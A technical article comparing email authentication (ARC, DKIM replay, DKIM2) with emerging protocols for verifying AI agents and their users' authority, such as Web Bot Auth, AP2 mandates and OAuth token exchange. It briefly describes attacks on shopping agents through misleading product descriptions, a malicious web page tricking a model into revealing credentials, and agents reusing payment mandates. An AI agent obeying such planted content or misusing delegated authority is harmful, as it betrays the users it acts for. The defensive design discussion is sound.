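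Adams and Levine propose to label ARC "Historic", the IETF's term for a retired specification. Seth (2026) replied on the working group's mailing list that ARC should stay until a successor such as DKIM2 retires it. According to Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026), the group's chair, Barry Leiba, similarly proposed on 14 November 2026 to declare the draft dead and revisit the question once DKIM2 is finished. As of 22 November, ARC was still officially an experiment. Suped, which sells DMARC monitoring, advises companies to keep ARC setups that work but never to accept a failing message just because its ARC chain is valid.

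### DKIM replay

A DKIM signature covers the message but not the envelope. A fraudster can exploit this by opening an account at a respected mail provider and sending one fraudulent message to a mailbox he controls. The provider signs the message, and he then sends exact copies to a million people from rented servers.

Every copy has a valid signature. The To line still shows the attacker's own mailbox, but servers deliver mail according to the envelope, as they do with blind copies. SPF either fails or passes only for an unrelated domain, but DMARC still passes because DKIM passes for the provider's domain, which matches the From line. The provider may limit its users to a few hundred messages a day, but that doesn't limit the copies, because the provider sent only one message. Spam filters that trust the provider may let the copies through.

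Timestamps and single-use numbers expose copied agent requests, but they are harder to use in mail because legitimate forwarding also produces delayed and repeated copies. To tell those copies from malicious ones, a receiver needs to know which route the sender intended.

### DKIM2: signing the route

DKIM2 would put the route into the signature. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) describe the design in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*. They work at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, companies that receive a great deal of mail. Each server that signs the message also signs the envelope addresses it is about to use. If Ana writes to the travelers' list and Belmar subscribes, the message arrives with two signatures:

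| Signing domain | Envelope sender | Envelope recipient |
|---|---|---|
| acme.example | ana@acme.example | travel@list.example |
| list.example | bounces@list.example | desk@belmar.example |

Belmar compares the newest signature with the envelope it received. It then checks that the links fit together, which they do because Acme addressed the message to list.example and list.example sent it on.

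The list must also record its changes as a "recipe" for undoing them. For Ana's message, the recipe could restore the subject "Booking 7731" and keep only lines 1 to 12 of the body, which removes the footer. Belmar applies the recipe, recovers the original and checks Acme's signature on it. This improves on ARC because Belmar no longer has to trust the list's claim that the message was genuine. Belmar can also see exactly what the list added, although it still has to judge whether the addition is harmless.

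An intermediary may declare that nobody can reconstruct a message's earlier body, as a security gateway might after removing a dangerous attachment. The message then can't pass full verification. Clayton and colleagues expect such declarations only where the intermediary and the next recipient have a contract.

The new version of DKIM makes replay harder. If a fraudster resends a signed message unchanged, the new recipient doesn't match the signed one. To add a signature for the new recipient, he needs a key for the domain where he received the message. He doesn't have that key if his mailbox is at another large provider, and if he uses his own domain, his signature is evidence that the mail came through him. An intermediary that sends a message to several addresses must also flag this, so a large receiver can look for many copies of the same original without the flag. Signatures expire after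 14 days. These defenses will probably be weaker while receivers accept both versions, since a fraudster could strip the new headers and replay a message with its old DKIM signature.

DKIM2 is not yet a standard. The ninth revision of the draft came out on 1 November 2026. In July, CaptainDNS's *DKIM2*, a vendor's overview, reported that the work was about seven months behind schedule but that three independent implementations had worked together. DKIM2 uses the same keys in the same DNS locations as DKIM, so Acme wouldn't have to publish new ones. Acme would need new signing software, as would the mailing lists and forwarders that change its mail.

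### What a pass means

Herr and Levine define a DMARC pass as showing only that a domain's owner authorized the use of the domain in a message. Belmar can therefore judge new mail from acme.example by how earlier mail from that domain turned out.

But the checks cover only the domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign, so a pass doesn't identify Ana. Belmar depends on Acme to stop one employee from writing as another. If someone steals Ana's password and sends mail through Acme's server, that mail will also pass.

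Passing these checks is no evidence that the sender is honest either. As with signed web requests, a fraudster with a lookalike domain can pass every check, and DMARC doesn't prevent this. Nor does it stop him from writing from crook.example with the display name "Acme Travel Desk", which may be all that a phone shows.

Nor does a pass show authority. If Ana asks for a suite at Acme's expense, Belmar still doesn't know whether Acme will pay.

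## Agent protocols: signed web requests and signed purchases

When Orbit's agent books a room through Belmar's website, it sends the request over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. The request usually includes a User-Agent header naming the sending software, but anyone can write "Orbit" there. Belmar could check the IP address instead, but if Orbit rents its servers from a cloud company, the address identifies the cloud company.

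### Web Bot Auth: signing a web request

Web Bot Auth is a planned IETF standard for signing automated requests. The current draft, by Meunier and Major of Cloudflare and Google, dates from 1 September 2026. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing chosen parts of a request. That standard leaves each application to decide which parts to sign and how to find the key, and the draft specifies both.

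Orbit's request for Ana's room could look like this, with the long values cut short:

```
POST /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: belmar.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:p4Xk...:
Signature-Agent: orbit="https://orbit.example"
Signature-Input: orbit=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="orbit");
                 created=1796464800; expires=1796465100;
                 keyid="h7Qm..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
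Signature: orbit=:mB3e...:
```

The `Signature-Agent` header shows where Orbit publishes its keys. `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts: the host (`@authority`), the type of request, the path, a hash of the body and the `Signature-Agent` entry itself. The creation and expiry times, given in seconds since 1970, make the signature valid from 10:00 to 10:05. `keyid` is a fingerprint of the public key that Belmar should use.

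Orbit must include both times and sign the Signature-Agent entry and either the host or the full address. Signing the other parts is optional. If Orbit signed only the host and that entry, the signature would be valid for any request to Belmar until it expired, and someone who copied it could use it to cancel bookings. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. They leave the body hash optional because most automated requests only fetch a page. In a booking, the dates and the price are in the body, so Belmar should require the hash.

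Belmar's server then checks the request:

1. It reads the three signature headers and looks for the tag `web-bot-auth`.
2. It searches its stored keys for one that came from orbit.example and has the right fingerprint.
3. If it has none, it fetches Orbit's key directory from a fixed address, `https://orbit.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature and the times.
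5. It hashes the body and compares the result with the signed hash.
6. It decides under its own rules whether to accept the booking.

Belmar has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it searched by fingerprint alone, a fraudster could publish a key at crook.example and send one request that correctly names that address, so that Belmar stores the key. He could then sign a second request that names orbit.example. Belmar would find the key in its store and attribute the request to Orbit without opening Orbit's directory.

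If the directory doesn't load, Belmar should treat the request as unverified and keep the keys it already has. Otherwise an outage at Orbit would cancel Orbit's keys everywhere. If the directory loads but the key is missing, Belmar should stop accepting the key. Orbit can withdraw a stolen key only by removing it from the directory, because the draft defines no revocation mechanism. The sample directory in the draft lets receivers keep their copy for a day, so a thief could go on using the key for up to a day after Orbit removes it.

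Once Belmar knows from another source that the domain belongs to Orbit, a valid signature is good evidence that Orbit operates the agent, but it provides no evidence about Ana. The draft excludes user authentication, authorization and delegation, and it advises against keys tied to one person because websites could use them to track that person. Orbit could add a signed header with Ana's name, but Belmar would have to rely on Orbit's claim that the agent acts for her.

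### How Web Bot Auth compares with DKIM

Web Bot Auth does for web requests roughly what DKIM does for mail, but the details differ:

| | DKIM | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the public key | DNS record under the signing domain | File on the signing domain's web server |
| How the receiver picks the key | Selector | Fingerprint |
| Body | Signed | Signed only if the sender adds a hash |
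| Destination | Envelope recipient not signed | Host signed |
| Match with the name the receiver relies on | Needs DMARC | Part of the key lookup |
| Sender's policy for requests that fail | Published through DMARC | None |

The signature covers the host, so a copied request works only at Belmar, whereas a fraudster can send one DKIM-signed message to a million mailboxes. Orbit's request above contains no single-use number, so a fraudster who resent it to Belmar at 10:04 could still book a second room. The draft allows such numbers but doesn't require them. To use them, Belmar must store each one until the signature expires, and if it has several servers, they must share those records.

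A fraudster can impersonate Orbit more easily by sending an unsigned request with "Orbit" in the User-Agent header, because the draft gives Orbit no way to announce that it signs everything. In mail, Acme can ask receivers to reject messages that fail DMARC. Meunier and Major also caution against inferring anything about the sender from a missing signature. Belmar can make its own rule for requests that mention Orbit, but it would first have to find out that Orbit always signs.

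Relays can break both kinds of signature. Many websites sit behind a proxy, a server that receives requests first and passes them on. If the proxy rewrites a signed path or header, the signature fails, just as Ana's DKIM signature fails after a mailing list edits her message. Even harmlessly reordering the search terms breaks a signature over the full address. But unlike a mailing list, the proxy works for Belmar, so it can check the signature itself and report the result over a private channel. Belmar therefore avoids the main problem with ARC, which was having to judge the honesty of thousands of unknown intermediaries.

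The sender can also use a relay. Suppose Orbit's agent uses a remote browser run by another company. The agent signs the request, and the browser company adds its own signature, which covers the agent's signature and everything the agent signed. By checking both signatures, Belmar learns that the browser company forwarded a request carrying Orbit's signature. It doesn't learn whether Orbit authorized the company to act for it, because the request lacks what the logic of Lampson and colleagues calls a handoff statement.

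### The Agent Transfer Protocol: mail servers for agents

Web Bot Auth assumes that Belmar's server is there to answer. Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Transfer Protocol*, published in October, propose a system closer to mail, in which an agent can be offline when a message arrives. (An unrelated internet draft by Chris Hood has the same name.) Each agent has an address such as travel@orbit.example, and each domain has a server. If Orbit's agent writes to desk@belmar.example, the message takes these steps:

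1. The agent logs in to Orbit's server and submits the message.
2. Orbit's server signs the whole message, including both addresses, the time and a single-use number.
3. It finds Belmar's server through the DNS and delivers the message.
4. Belmar's server fetches Orbit's public key from the DNS, checks the message and stores it.
5. Belmar's agent collects the message when it next comes online.

The design combines protections that email acquired separately. The key's domain must match the domain in the sender's address, so the protocol needs no separate DMARC check. A domain can list the IP addresses that may send for it, as in SPF. The signature covers the recipient's address, which prevents the kind of replay that DKIM is vulnerable to. The receiving server also rejects messages that are more than five minutes old or that reuse a message number it has already seen from that sender. The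 signature stays with the stored message, so Belmar's agent can check it again later if Orbit's key is still available.

Qiu and colleagues tested a prototype with language-model agents for a travel service, an airline and a hotel. While the travel service's agent was offline for about six minutes, the airline sent notice of a changed flight. In all ten runs, the agent later read the notice, updated the itinerary and booked the right hotel night, including five runs in which a new copy of the agent took over at a different network address. The servers also rejected eight kinds of malicious message, three times each, including one signed with a valid key from the wrong domain. These tests show that the checks work as designed on one machine with a trusted DNS, but not how the system would perform against real attackers.

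The five-minute limit makes delivery more vulnerable to outages. The sending server gives up after about 255 seconds if the receiving server refuses every connection. When the researchers interrupted the receiving server for 270 seconds, three or four messages expired in each run. The sender is notified that a message has expired only if it has asked for an acknowledgment.

A valid message proves only which domain it came from. Qiu and colleagues leave the author's identity and any delegation to other mechanisms. A domain's owner may also hire another company to run its server. If Acme hired Orbit for this, the agent could send messages from acme.example, and Belmar would not see that Orbit was involved. The same information is lost when Orbit sends mail signed with a DKIM key for Acme's domain.

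### AP2: signing a purchase

For a purchase, Belmar wants to know that someone approved the booking and will pay for it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, covers both with mandates, signed statements of what a user allows an agent to buy or do. The mandates' names have changed since the first version. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) still describes an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open, setting limits for a later purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

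Besides Orbit's shopping agent and Belmar, a purchase involves Belmar's payment processor and a credential provider, which supplies the means of payment. In this example, the credential provider is Ana's bank. Ana reviews and approves the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run ordinary software without a language model.

If Ana is present, the purchase goes as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

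1. The agent chooses a room, and Belmar signs the checkout: two nights for €380.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. The trusted surface shows them to Ana, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them with her key.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the bank. The bank checks it and returns a payment token.
4. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to Belmar. Belmar compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and starts the payment.
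5. Belmar's processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout.
6. Belmar signs a receipt for the booking, and the processor signs one for the payment.

Hashes tie these documents together. The field names below come from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

```
H = hash of the checkout that Belmar signed

Checkout Mandate    checkout_hash  = H
Payment Mandate     transaction_id = H
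                    payee = Belmar, amount = 380.00 EUR
Checkout Receipt    reference = hash of the Checkout Mandate
Payment Receipt     reference = hash of the Payment Mandate
```

If the agent tried to use Ana's payment approval for another booking, H would not match. The bank receives H, the payee, the amount and the card, but it doesn't need to see which room Ana booked. The bank could try to work out the room by hashing likely bookings until one gave H. To prevent this, AP2 requires Belmar to use a signature method that gives a different result each time, even for the same booking.

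AP2 lets the "user's" signature come from Ana's own key or, if the receiving parties trust the company that provides the agent, from that company's key. The example open Checkout Mandate in AP2's documentation has the key name "agent-provider-key-1". When Orbit signs with its own key, Belmar relies on Orbit's statement that Ana approved the booking. If a stranger had opened an Orbit account in her name, the mandate would still pass, and the bank would have to notice that the stranger had no right to use her card.

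The mandates also have no field for an employer. If Ana pays with an Acme card, the bank decides whether she may use it, and Belmar learns only that the payment succeeded. This may be enough for a hotel that mainly wants its money, and Belmar doesn't have to decide whether to trust a statement from a company it has never dealt with. But Belmar can't tell from the payment whether the booking follows Acme's travel rules.

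### Purchases while the user is away

Now suppose Ana wants the agent to book as soon as a room costs less than €200 a night, even if she is asleep. She approves two open mandates in advance:

```
Open Checkout Mandate
  merchants:    Belmar or Hotel Corso
  items:        double room or twin room, two nights
  agent's key:  public key of Orbit's agent
  expires:      tomorrow, 18:00

Open Payment Mandate
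  payees:       Belmar or Hotel Corso
  amount:       at most 400.00 EUR
  linked to:    hash of the open Checkout Mandate
  agent's key:  public key of Orbit's agent
  expires:      tomorrow, 18:00
```

When Belmar offers a room for €190 a night, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own private key. Each contains a hash of the corresponding open mandate. Belmar receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates, and the bank receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. Both recipients check that the open mandate names the agent's key and that the purchase stays within the limits. Each pair forms a delegation chain with two links, and the rule of attenuation applies to it. The agent reveals only the entries each recipient needs, so Belmar sees its own name on Ana's list but not Corso's.

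The limits suit goods with catalog numbers. Ana can list the rooms she would accept by their item numbers, but Belmar's software can't check a condition like "a quiet room." If Belmar can't tell whether an offer meets a condition, it can return an error so that Ana comes back to approve the purchase herself.

The agent might also use the same open mandates at both hotels. AP2 forbids it from presenting them again unless the first attempt was rejected. But AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so a rule that relies on the agent's compliance gives limited protection. The bank is better placed to stop reuse, because it can enforce AP2's limits on the total budget and the number of purchases if it keeps a record of earlier payments under the same mandate. Two hotels that check delegation chains separately have no such shared record.

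Limits help only if somebody sets them, because AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as one that nobody has violated. Louck and colleagues, who used misleading product descriptions to attack AP2 agents, found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits. The sample agent for absent users does set a price range and a list of payees. AP2 doesn't yet cover transferring a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so if Orbit's agent uses a sub-agent, the two need some other arrangement.

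If Ana later disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts can show what she approved and what each party saw. Someone first has to collect them, because Belmar or the agent holds the Checkout Mandate and the bank may have only the Payment Mandate. AP2 doesn't specify how long the parties must keep these records, how they should retrieve them or who bears the loss.

### Visa, Mastercard and the FIDO Alliance

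Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, at first for its own network. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the agent signs its web request, and the merchant rebuilds the signed text and checks it with the agent's public key. The protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures and follows Web Bot Auth, but adds a list of approved agents. Merchants check signatures against a registry that Visa keeps, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. A fraudster with a lookalike domain would therefore also need Visa's approval. This gives Belmar outside evidence about Orbit that Web Bot Auth doesn't provide, though the quality of that evidence depends on how carefully Visa vets agents.

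The request also indicates that the agent wants to look at or buy a specific product, and whether the customer already has an account with the merchant. The agent can add payment data, which Visa's *From bot to buyer* describes as tokenized credentials that stand in for the card number. The account information helps Belmar recognize Ana as a returning guest, but it doesn't prove that she approved the booking.

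Mastercard's Verifiable Intent deals with that approval by creating a record of what the user authorized. *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Mastercard developed it with Google and announced it in March 2026. Louck and colleagues class it as proof that helps settle disputes after a purchase but doesn't prevent a bad one.

Both AP2 and Verifiable Intent are now with the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for passkeys, which replace passwords with keys on a person's own devices. On 28 April 2026, the alliance announced work in two groups. One, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, will develop secure ways for users to delegate actions to agents. The other will write specifications for purchases by agents, starting from the Google and Mastercard contributions. Mastercard chairs it with Visa, so Visa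 has a say in the result even though it owns the rival protocol. The groups have started work, but Belmar can't yet ask an agent for "FIDO" proof of a purchase.

If Orbit's agent used each existing scheme, Belmar and Ana's bank would get the following evidence:

| Scheme | Belmar | Ana's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Someone with a key at orbit.example signed the request | None |
| AP2, Ana present | Ana approved this booking, or Orbit vouches that she did | Ana approved this payment, or Orbit vouches that she did |
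| AP2, Ana absent | The booking is within limits that Ana or Orbit signed | The payment is within limits that Ana or Orbit signed |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent on Visa's list sent the request | A payment token, if the agent sends one |
| Verifiable Intent | A record of what Ana authorized, for use in a dispute | The same record |

The schemes can work together. Belmar could use a signed request to decide whether to let the agent browse its prices, and ask for a mandate only when the agent wants to book.

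### Mandates signed with a passkey

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes that the user always sign the mandate with a passkey. A passkey is a key pair for a single website, often held in secure hardware. The browser determines which site is requesting a signature, so a lookalike site can't obtain one meant for the real site. The user has to confirm each use, for example with a fingerprint, so an agent can't simply have its own passkey.

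Ganesan therefore gives the agent a different set of keys, one for each service it uses. A separate program, the Agent Authenticator, holds them in secure hardware and signs for the agent. The language model never has access to the keys. It also can't choose which website a signature is for, because the software that runs the agent takes the site's name from the actual connection.

Before the agent can use a key at Belmar, Ana must sign a mandate. The mandate specifies the agent's key, the services and actions she allows, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and an expiry time. In a normal passkey login, the website sends a random value, called a challenge, for the passkey to sign. Here the challenge is the hash of the mandate, so existing passkeys work without changes.

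Suppose Ana's mandate lets the agent search and hold rooms but requires fresh approval for payment. When the agent tries to pay €380, the authenticator sends a summary to her phone, and her passkey signs a hash of that request. The approval works once and only for that payment. Belmar checks the approval together with the mandate, the agent's signature and a counter that must rise each time. If the counter doesn't rise, somebody may have cloned the key, and Belmar revokes the key. If the agent passes a task to another agent, the new mandate may only narrow the services, actions and lifetime.

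This would give Belmar better evidence of Ana's consent than an AP2 mandate that Orbit signed on her behalf. It probably helps less at a hotel she has never used, since the design links the agent's key to her account with each service. It also doesn't show whether Acme allows her to spend its money.

Ganesan designed the system mainly for agents that write and publish software, and has not yet built a full version. The security analysis is informal. On most desktop computers, hardware can stop malicious code from copying a key, but the operating system can't reliably prove which program asked for a signature. Fresh approval protects the riskiest actions, as long as Ana reads what her phone shows her. If the agent asks too often, she may start to approve requests without looking. Ganesan notes that only user studies can show whether people review such prompts carefully.

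## Agent protocols: tokens that name the user and the agent

Besides making a purchase, Ana may want Orbit's agent to look up her past stays or move booking 7731 to another week. To do this, the agent needs access to her guest account at Belmar. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where people let one application use their account at another.

### The consent flow

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend the ordinary OAuth consent flow for a user who delegates to an agent. In Ana's case it takes these steps:

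1. Orbit's agent sends Ana's browser to Belmar's authorization server with a request for permission to read and change bookings.
2. Ana logs in there, preferably with a passkey. The agent never sees her login.
3. Belmar shows her what Orbit is asking for, and she approves it.
4. Belmar sends her browser back to Orbit with an authorization code.
5. Orbit's agent sends the code straight to Belmar's authorization server and proves its own identity.
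6. The server returns an access token, which the agent attaches to its requests to Belmar's booking service.

Belmar's authorization server has now checked both Ana and the agent. The booking service is often a separate program, though, so it has to rely on the token to identify them. OAuth's base standard doesn't specify what a token contains. Many servers use the JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of named values called claims. In a JWT access token, the claim `sub` identifies Ana and `client_id` identifies the agent.

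Kasselman and colleagues require services to take both claims into account. A booking service that Belmar built for human guests may read only `sub`, treat the request as Ana's, and write "Ana canceled 7731" in its log. If the agent canceled the wrong room, the log wouldn't show that software was involved. The service also couldn't apply stricter rules to agents.

Even the `client_id` may not show a service which copy of an agent it is dealing with. Orbit might run a thousand copies of its agent for a thousand customers, and the identifier could stand for the product or for the one copy that works for Ana. The IETF's OAuth group and its group on program identity discussed this in a joint session in November 2026. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that OAuth's users have not always been precise about the distinction.

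### How an unknown agent introduces itself

In step 5, Belmar has to recognize Orbit's agent. Traditionally, a developer at Orbit would have filled in a form on Belmar's website to get a client identifier. That doesn't work when the agent found Belmar only a few seconds ago.

One alternative is dynamic registration, in which the agent's software sends a description of itself to a registration address at Belmar, and Belmar replies with a new identifier. The identifier works only at Belmar, which has to keep a record for every program that applies. The description is also just the applicant's claim, so a fraudster can register as "Orbit Travel".

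The other is a metadata document. Orbit publishes its description on its own website, and the address of the document serves as the client identifier:

```
https://orbit.example/agent.json

{
  "client_id":     "https://orbit.example/agent.json",
  "client_name":   "Orbit Travel",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://orbit.example/callback"],
  "jwks_uri":      "https://orbit.example/keys.json"
}
```

Belmar fetches the document when it first receives the identifier, so Orbit doesn't need to register anywhere and can use the same identifier at every hotel. A fraudster can copy the identifier into his own request, but Belmar will send the authorization code only to a return address listed in the document, and that address belongs to Orbit. The fraudster also lacks the private keys that match the public keys at the last address.

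As with Web Bot Auth, a fraudster with a lookalike domain can pass this check. Ana could notice the lookalike only if Belmar's consent screen showed the domain next to the name.

### Token exchange: the subject and the actor

Suppose Orbit's agent leaves the payment to a specialist agent at pay.example. If Orbit's agent passed on its own access token, the payment agent could also cancel Ana's bookings, and Belmar would mistake it for Orbit. Kasselman and colleagues advise against forwarding tokens this way.

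Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to trade one token for another. Someone, here the payment agent, sends Belmar's authorization server a request like this, with the long names shortened:

```
grant_type    = token-exchange
subject_token = the token that Ana approved
actor_token   = a token that identifies the payment agent
resource      = https://api.belmar.example/payments
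scope         = pay_booking
```

The subject is the party the agent is making the request for, in this case Ana. The actor is the party that will use the new token. A request must include a subject token, but the actor token is optional.

The server can issue two kinds of token in return. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Ana, so the payment service can't distinguish the payment agent from her, though the server can limit the token to one task or a few minutes. With delegation, the token identifies both and shows that the payment agent is acting for Ana. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, a delegation token corresponds roughly to the compound party "Orbit for Ana", whereas impersonation lets the agent speak as Ana herself. Jones and colleagues leave the choice to the authorization server, so sending an actor token doesn't guarantee that the new token will identify the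 actor.

The server should check the identity of whoever requests the exchange, since otherwise a thief with one stolen token could trade it for others. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Ana withdraws her original approval, the payment agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless Belmar has built a way to cancel it.

### Nested actors

If the server records the whole path, the payment agent's token could look like this once decoded:

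```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.belmar.example",
  "aud":   "https://api.belmar.example/payments",
  "sub":   "ana@acme.example",
  "scope": "pay_booking",
  "exp":   1796465100,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://pay.example/agent.json",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://orbit.example/agent.json"
    }
  }
}
```

Belmar's authorization server (`iss`) issued the token for its payment service (`aud`), and it expires at 10:05. Ana is the subject. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, the payment agent. The `act` claim nested inside it identifies the previous actor, Orbit's agent. A third agent would be named in a new outer `act` claim, with the other two nested inside it.

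The payment service may base its decision on the main claims and the current actor, but not on Orbit's entry. Under the token exchange standard, earlier actors "remain informational only" (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*). If Belmar has banned a reseller for fraud and the reseller's agent is the inner entry, the payment service may log that entry but isn't supposed to refuse the payment because of it.

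The standard doesn't define how servers should preserve the path or how a recipient could validate it. Only the issuing server signs the token, so if that server left the reseller out, the shorter token would be just as valid. A ban based on inner entries would therefore catch the reseller only where servers had recorded it correctly. Belmar can enforce the ban better at its own authorization server, by refusing the exchange when the reseller's agent asks for a token.

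### From Acme's login system to Belmar's

So far, Belmar's own server has issued every token, because Ana had an account there. If her authority comes from Acme, Belmar needs something from Acme's server. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get it. In this example, Ana has logged in at Acme, and Orbit's agent already holds an Acme token for her.

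1. The agent finds the address of Belmar's authorization server, for example in a file that Belmar's booking service publishes.
2. It sends its Acme token to Acme's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to Belmar's. This is a token exchange.
3. Acme's server checks the request against its own policy and returns a signed grant.
4. The agent presents the grant to Belmar's authorization server.
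5. Belmar's server checks Acme's signature and the address on the grant, works out who Ana is in its own records, and issues an access token.
6. The agent uses that token at the booking service.

The grant in step 3 is a JWT:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.acme.example",
  "sub": "ana@acme.example",
  "aud": "https://login.belmar.example",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796464860
}
```

It has the same five fields as the sample grant in the draft, none of which identifies the agent. Belmar can learn about the agent if the agent authenticates itself in step 4 or if Acme adds a claim about it. Acme can also remove claims that Belmar doesn't need, such as Ana's department.

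The `aud` field should list only Belmar's server. If the grant also listed Hotel Corso's server, Belmar could present the grant to Corso and get access in Ana's name.

The grant and the access token each last 60 seconds in the draft's samples. If Acme dismisses Ana and its server immediately stops issuing grants, an agent that had just received one could wait until its last second to use it, then get another minute from the access token. Her access would end within two minutes. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise Belmar not to issue refresh tokens, which would let the agent get new access tokens from Belmar after Ana's session at Acme had ended. The agent therefore has to keep going back to Acme, which brings back the dependence and the loss of privacy that Reece objects to.

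A related method, the identity assertion grant, suits companies whose staff use one login for many outside services. When Ana signs in to Orbit with her Acme login, Acme's identity provider gives Orbit a signed statement of who she is. Orbit's agent sends that statement to the identity provider and receives a grant for Belmar's server. The remaining steps are the same. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this method when every authorization server involved already trusts the same identity provider, because Ana then doesn't have to log in again.

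With either method, Belmar gets evidence that comes from Acme. How much that evidence proves depends on its claims. The grant above shows that Acme recognizes Ana and was willing to issue a grant for Belmar, but not that Acme will pay €380.

### What Acme and Belmar must agree on first

The flow works only if the two companies have settled several things in advance:

| Needed beforehand | What happens without it |
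|---|---|
| Belmar trusts Acme's public keys and Acme's right to issue grants | Belmar can't validate the grant |
| Acme's server recognizes Belmar's as a destination | Acme must refuse the exchange |
| Belmar can match ana@acme.example to a guest or create one | Belmar must refuse the grant |
| Both give the same meaning to claims about permissions | Belmar may allow more or less than Acme intended |

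Belmar could fetch Acme's keys from an address that Acme publishes, so the companies wouldn't have to exchange them by hand. Belmar would still have to decide whether to trust that address.

If Acme writes the claim "limit: 200", Belmar has to know whether the limit is per night or per stay, and whether it includes tax. The draft specifies no format for such claims.

Orbit needs arrangements too, since its agent has to be a client that Acme's server accepts. A hotel chain that puts up hundreds of Acme's staff each year might find all this worthwhile, but a small hotel that gets one booking from Acme probably won't. Reece treats the lack of any such agreement as the general case.

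### The WIMSE draft: an identity for the agent itself

Orbit's agent has to prove its own identity to both authorization servers. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Okta, AWS and other companies, also covers this. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) adopted the draft in September 2026. A workload is a running program, and the draft treats an agent as a workload. It describes how to combine existing protocols and defines no new ones.

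Each agent gets exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://orbit.example/agents/travel`. Here `orbit.example` is Orbit's trust domain, and `/agents/travel` identifies the agent within it. Orbit's identity system then issues a credential that binds the identifier to a public key. It can first check what software is running and on what machine, and it repeats this check when the agent renews the credential.

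The credential must expire and should be short-lived, so that a thief has little time to use it. Kasselman and colleagues consider fixed API keys unsuitable for agents. They also forbid giving the language model access to any credential, so that a malicious web page can't make the model reveal one.

An agent can use its credential to open an encrypted connection in which both ends present certificates. If a proxy at Belmar ends that connection and opens a new one, the booking service behind it never receives the agent's certificate. The agent can instead attach a signed proof to each request. In one format, the proof includes the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the credential. HTTP Message Signatures, which Web Bot Auth also builds on, are another option.

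The draft keeps the agent's identity separate from the user's. The access token identifies the agent in `client_id` and Ana in `sub`, and companies must record both in their audit logs. If Acme disables Ana's account, it can notify Belmar through an existing system for security alerts. Belmar must then stop honoring the affected tokens, but subscribing to those alerts is optional.

When Belmar wants Ana to confirm an expensive booking, the authorization server has to get her approval, for example through a message to her phone. A click in Orbit's chat window doesn't count as authorization. The authors acknowledge that the existing protocol for such messages doesn't fit well when approval is needed mid-task. They also leave out the step of turning "find me a quiet room" into a list of permissions, where an agent might ask for far too much.

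When a request goes from Orbit to Belmar, Belmar can verify the credential's signature but not the checks Orbit made on the software and the machine. Belmar therefore has only as much reason to rely on the credential as it has to trust Orbit's identity system.

### Signed chains of actors

Several people have proposed ways to make the nested list of actors more useful. An agent may carry its authority in a grant at one step and in an access token at the next, but existing specifications give no consistent way to represent the actors in both. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would provide one and would also classify the actors by type, so that Belmar could tell, for example, that an entry refers to an AI agent and not to a person.

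Prasad and colleagues want Belmar to be able to validate the path across successive exchanges. Their draft defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the path a recipient sees and in whether the path is "declared" or "verified". The recipient has to trust the server that issued the token for a declared path, whereas a verified path would come with cryptographic evidence.

How much of the path to disclose is a concern for intermediaries. A full path would show Belmar every supplier Orbit used for the booking, and Orbit may regard that list as a trade secret. If Belmar sees only the current actor, it again cannot tell whether the banned reseller took part.

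Prasad and colleagues build on token exchange, so their chains need an authorization server at each step, while Asor's do not. A list of actors also can't prove attenuation by itself, even if every entry is genuine, because it shows who handled the request but not what each was allowed to do. McGuinness's proposal looks easier for a hotel to adopt, but it would do less to expose a dishonest server.

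### Which parts are standard or in use

These proposals have reached different stages at the IETF:

| Stage | Features |
|---|---|
| Published standard | Consent flow, dynamic registration, token exchange with nested actors |
| Approved and awaiting publication in August 2026 | Identity chaining |
| Draft adopted by a working group | Metadata documents, identity assertion grant, WIMSE agent draft |
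| Individual draft | McGuinness's actor profile, Prasad and colleagues' actor chains |

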